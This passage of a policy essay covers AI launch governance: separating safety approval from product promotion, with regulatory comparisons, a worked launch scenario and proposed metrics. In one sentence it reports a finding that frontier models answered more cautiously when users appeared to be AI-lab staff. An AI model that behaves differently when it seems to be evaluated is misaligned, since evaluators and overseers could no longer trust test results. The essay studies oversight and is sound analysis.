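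1. internal controls to monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
4. an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

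The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
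| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline.

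The four layers don't stop gatekeepers from also promoting launches. A company could, for example, put its most popular conference speaker in charge of the internal team. The layers also concern whether controls work, and they don't give anyone the power to stop a launch. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a related gap. The accord doesn't define independence for the outside auditors or explain how to handle their conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards. But the gap is real, and Anthropic's rules for its own outside reviewers show that a company can write a definition.

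The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring separation. Companies that sign its safety chapter can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. They agree to assign separate responsibilities for managing severe risks, monitoring that work, giving the board assurance about it and overseeing all of it. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to do so without bias. The code does not explicitly ban a company's chief evaluator from also running its product launches, but a regulator could cite that passage against a company that allowed it.

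California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies decide how to structure launch approval. Large developers must publish a framework that covers areas such as their internal governance and how they review risk assessments before deploying a model. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies ways to verify their claims. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have since drawn on it. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger. This helps a gatekeeper who objects, but the company can still ask the same person to promote the model.

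SB 53 could make the separation of approval from promotion enforceable, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a developer promised in its framework that nobody who approves a model may help sell it, breaking that promise could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise leaving the promise out.

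### The case for keeping safety staff close to the product

Many people who care about safety want gatekeepers to work more closely with product teams. Their best argument is that a reviewer who first sees a finished model can approve it, reject it or ask for a patch, while someone who was there during training might have changed the model itself. The reviewer may also be too late to address dangers that arise before launch, as OpenAI found with Astra.

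Hospitals provide some of the best evidence for this view. In a 1999 study by Lucian Leape and colleagues, a senior pharmacist joined doctors on their rounds in an intensive care unit. Preventable harm from prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, while a comparison unit showed no such improvement. The pharmacist could speak up while the doctor was still deciding what to prescribe, and doctors accepted 362 of the 366 recommendations about their orders.

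Surveys of people in software teams provide evidence against requiring approval from outside the team. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. If the same were true of AI launches, a separate gatekeeper would delay launches without making anyone safer.

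The surveys may be a poor guide to AI launches because they were about failures such as a website going down, which the team itself suffers from and can usually reverse quickly. The team and the approver therefore want much the same thing. A loan officer who earns more by lending has different interests from the bank's risk managers, whose veto cut defaults by more than half in Berg's study. An AI launch is more like the loan when the people launching it get most of the benefit and others would suffer most of the harm.

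The pharmacist also had nothing to sell. The hospital study supports having safety staff present when decisions are made, but not asking them to promote the result. Doctors had little reason to defend a wrong dose once someone pointed it out, whereas a launch team may have months of work and a public announcement to defend.

Being close to the product also helps people understand it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. A separate department can also let everyone else stop worrying about safety. The FDA's Joseph Famulare faced this tension in drug factories. In BioPharm International's *Manufacturing quality systems guidance spurs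 improvement*, he backed keeping a separate quality unit while stressing that "quality is everyone's job".

Companies give similar reasons. When OpenAI dissolved its team on long-term risks in May 2024, it said that spreading the work more deeply across its research would help it meet its safety goals. In October 2022 a Microsoft vice-president told the company's ethics and society team, which was shrinking from about 30 people to about seven, that product teams would now do more of the work. According to Platformer, he also said that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team the following March, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. The plan to integrate the work may have been sincere, but it also suited Microsoft's push to release products quickly.

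In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people but thinks this plan goes too far. He expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

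Tests by recognizable insiders could also make a model look slightly safer than it will be for customers. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, varied who appeared to be talking to frontier models. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effect was small on average.

### Advisers inside, approval elsewhere

Safety staff who work inside a product team are useful mostly for their advice, and the danger arises mostly when they also approve launches. A company can therefore keep them in the team as advisers and have someone else give approval. NASA's engineers with technical authority work partly this way, since they see a project every day but report through a separate chain of command.

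As with friendly boards, people may stop confiding in an adviser who talks to the approver. One compromise is to put test results, incidents and unfinished safeguards in a record that the approver can read at any time, whatever the launch team prefers, but let the adviser keep informal discussions private. A researcher could then ask for help with a half-understood problem without triggering a review. If the problem turned out to be real, it would go into the record.

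Advisers would still grow fond of their team, so they should change teams periodically. Under American law, the lead partner on a company's financial audit must step down after five years. At an AI company, where a model may take less than a year to develop, advisers could move after every second launch. They would lose some knowledge with each move, which matters when few people understand the system.

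### One launch, step by step

Suppose a developer is training a model that it hopes to release in June. A safety adviser has worked with the team since January. In March she notices that the model has become good at breaking into computer networks. She helps the team build a filter against hacking requests and enters the finding in the record.

In April two assessors from a separate department receive the model. They report to the chief safety officer, whom the board appointed and who has no part in the launch. Before testing, the assessors write down what would count against a release: a filter that stops fewer than 95% of disguised hacking requests, or an estimated chance of serious harm in the first year of 1% or higher. Agreeing on these limits early protects the assessors from a shift in the burden of proof, much as a charter protects the monitors of a clinical trial.

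The filter stops only 88%. Each assessor writes down an estimate of the risk before hearing the other's or speaking to any executive. One puts it at 3% and the other at 1.5%. The chief safety officer refuses a general release but approves a restricted one to 200 customers whose identities the company has checked.

The chief executive disagrees. A rival is about to release a similar model, and she thinks the assessors have exaggerated the danger. She cannot launch on her own authority, but she can ask the board's safety committee for an override. Her request has to include:

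- the safety officer's advice, in its original wording
- her reasons for rejecting it, and the evidence for them
- any conditions she would accept, such as closer monitoring
- a date on which the override would expire.

The committee hears both of them and rejects her request. If it had approved the launch, the directors who voted for it would have signed the record, and the safety officer would not have had to change the advice to match. Protecting the original advice is the most important part of the procedure, because at Thiokol and in the Women's Health Initiative the people in charge could get the advice changed, so they didn't need to overrule it.

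The model goes to the 200 customers in June, and the company publishes two documents. The marketing team writes the announcement. The assessors write and sign the risk report, which includes the 88% result and the range of their estimates. Marketing staff may point out factual errors in the report but cannot edit its conclusions. Security staff may remove details that would help an attacker. The board committee sees the full text, so it can tell whether anyone has removed something merely because it was embarrassing. An assessor also checks the safety claims in the announcement and can correct false ones without having to say anything in the model's favour.

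By late July an improved filter stops 96%, new estimates are below 1%, and the safety officer signs the general release. Someone else is in charge of withdrawing the model if it proves more dangerous than expected, because people who have approved a product are slow to admit that it is failing.

The structure has cost the company about seven weeks of general sales and the salaries of a separate department. In the earlier example, releasing a model with a 1.5% risk lost $5 million on average, so a department that cost $4 million a year would pay for itself by stopping one such launch annually. But cancelling one safe launch by mistake would lose $9 million, which would outweigh that gain. Such mistakes would cost much less if the company could delay or restrict a release instead of cancelling it.

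The procedure would not have helped if the adviser had missed the hacking ability in March and the assessors had not tested for it. It also relies on directors who are willing to turn down a chief executive when a rival is close behind her.

### What a small firm can do

A company with 12 employees cannot afford a separate safety department. FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) allows one person at a small drug manufacturer to do both production and quality work "in very limited circumstances", according to BioPharm International. It recommends that another qualified person outside production periodically review that person's quality work. EU banking law also lets a smaller bank give the risk management role to a senior person with other duties, if those duties don't create a conflict of interest.

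A small AI firm could apply the same principle by having different people approve and present each model. Two senior engineers could alternate between these roles. The firm could also pay an outside evaluator for a second opinion on its riskiest releases, and give one director who doesn't work there the right to see every safety objection. These measures cost little, but in a firm of 12, everyone will still know which answer the founder wants.

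Any exception for small firms should depend on how dangerous the product is as well as on the number of employees. A small firm that adapts someone else's model for dentists can reasonably let one person both approve and promote the product. But small size should not exempt a firm that trains a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and if that firm can't afford a second reviewer, it probably doesn't have the money to release the model safely.

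### What to measure

A company can use the override rate to check whether separating the two jobs has made a difference, but the rate is easy to misread because it leaves out objections that gatekeepers withdraw. Suppose gatekeepers object to 10 of 40 launches. They withdraw eight of the objections after meetings with executives, and the chief executive overrules one of the other two. The company records only one override in 40 launches, although nine of the ten objections failed.

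The company should count how often the gatekeepers' advice on a launch changes between the first written version and the last, and in which direction. Some changes will be right, because launch teams fix problems and supply missing facts. If nearly all the changes favour the launch and few follow new evidence, the gatekeepers are probably giving in to pressure. Internal auditors should keep these figures, because a manager who has to report withdrawn objections can discourage people from writing them down.

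Other useful numbers are easy to collect:

- the days that assessors asked for and the days they got
- releases, including tests and updates, that reached users without a review
- what happened to the pay and careers of people who blocked a launch, compared with those who approved one.

A blind second review comes closest to measuring the effect of a promotional role. The second reviewer has no stake in the launch and does not know who the first reviewer was or what they decided. If the two disagree on six files out of 20, and the reviewer with the promotional role is more lenient in five of the six, that is only weak evidence of bias. A split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen about 11% of the time even if neither reviewer tended to be more lenient. A developer with a few major launches a year would need to include minor updates and old files to learn much.

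Blind reviews can show that two people disagree, but they can't show who is right. Auditors could estimate how often a gatekeeper misses dangers by slipping in files with a known problem, such as the records of an old model with one alarming test result hidden in an appendix. In the earlier example, a separate gatekeeper was worth having only if they missed fewer than one risky launch in nine, so they could miss at most one of 18 planted files. Reviewers might recognize a planted file, and the test would cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. Even so, a company that ran it on both kinds of gatekeeper would have better evidence about its own staff than anyone has published about an AI developer.
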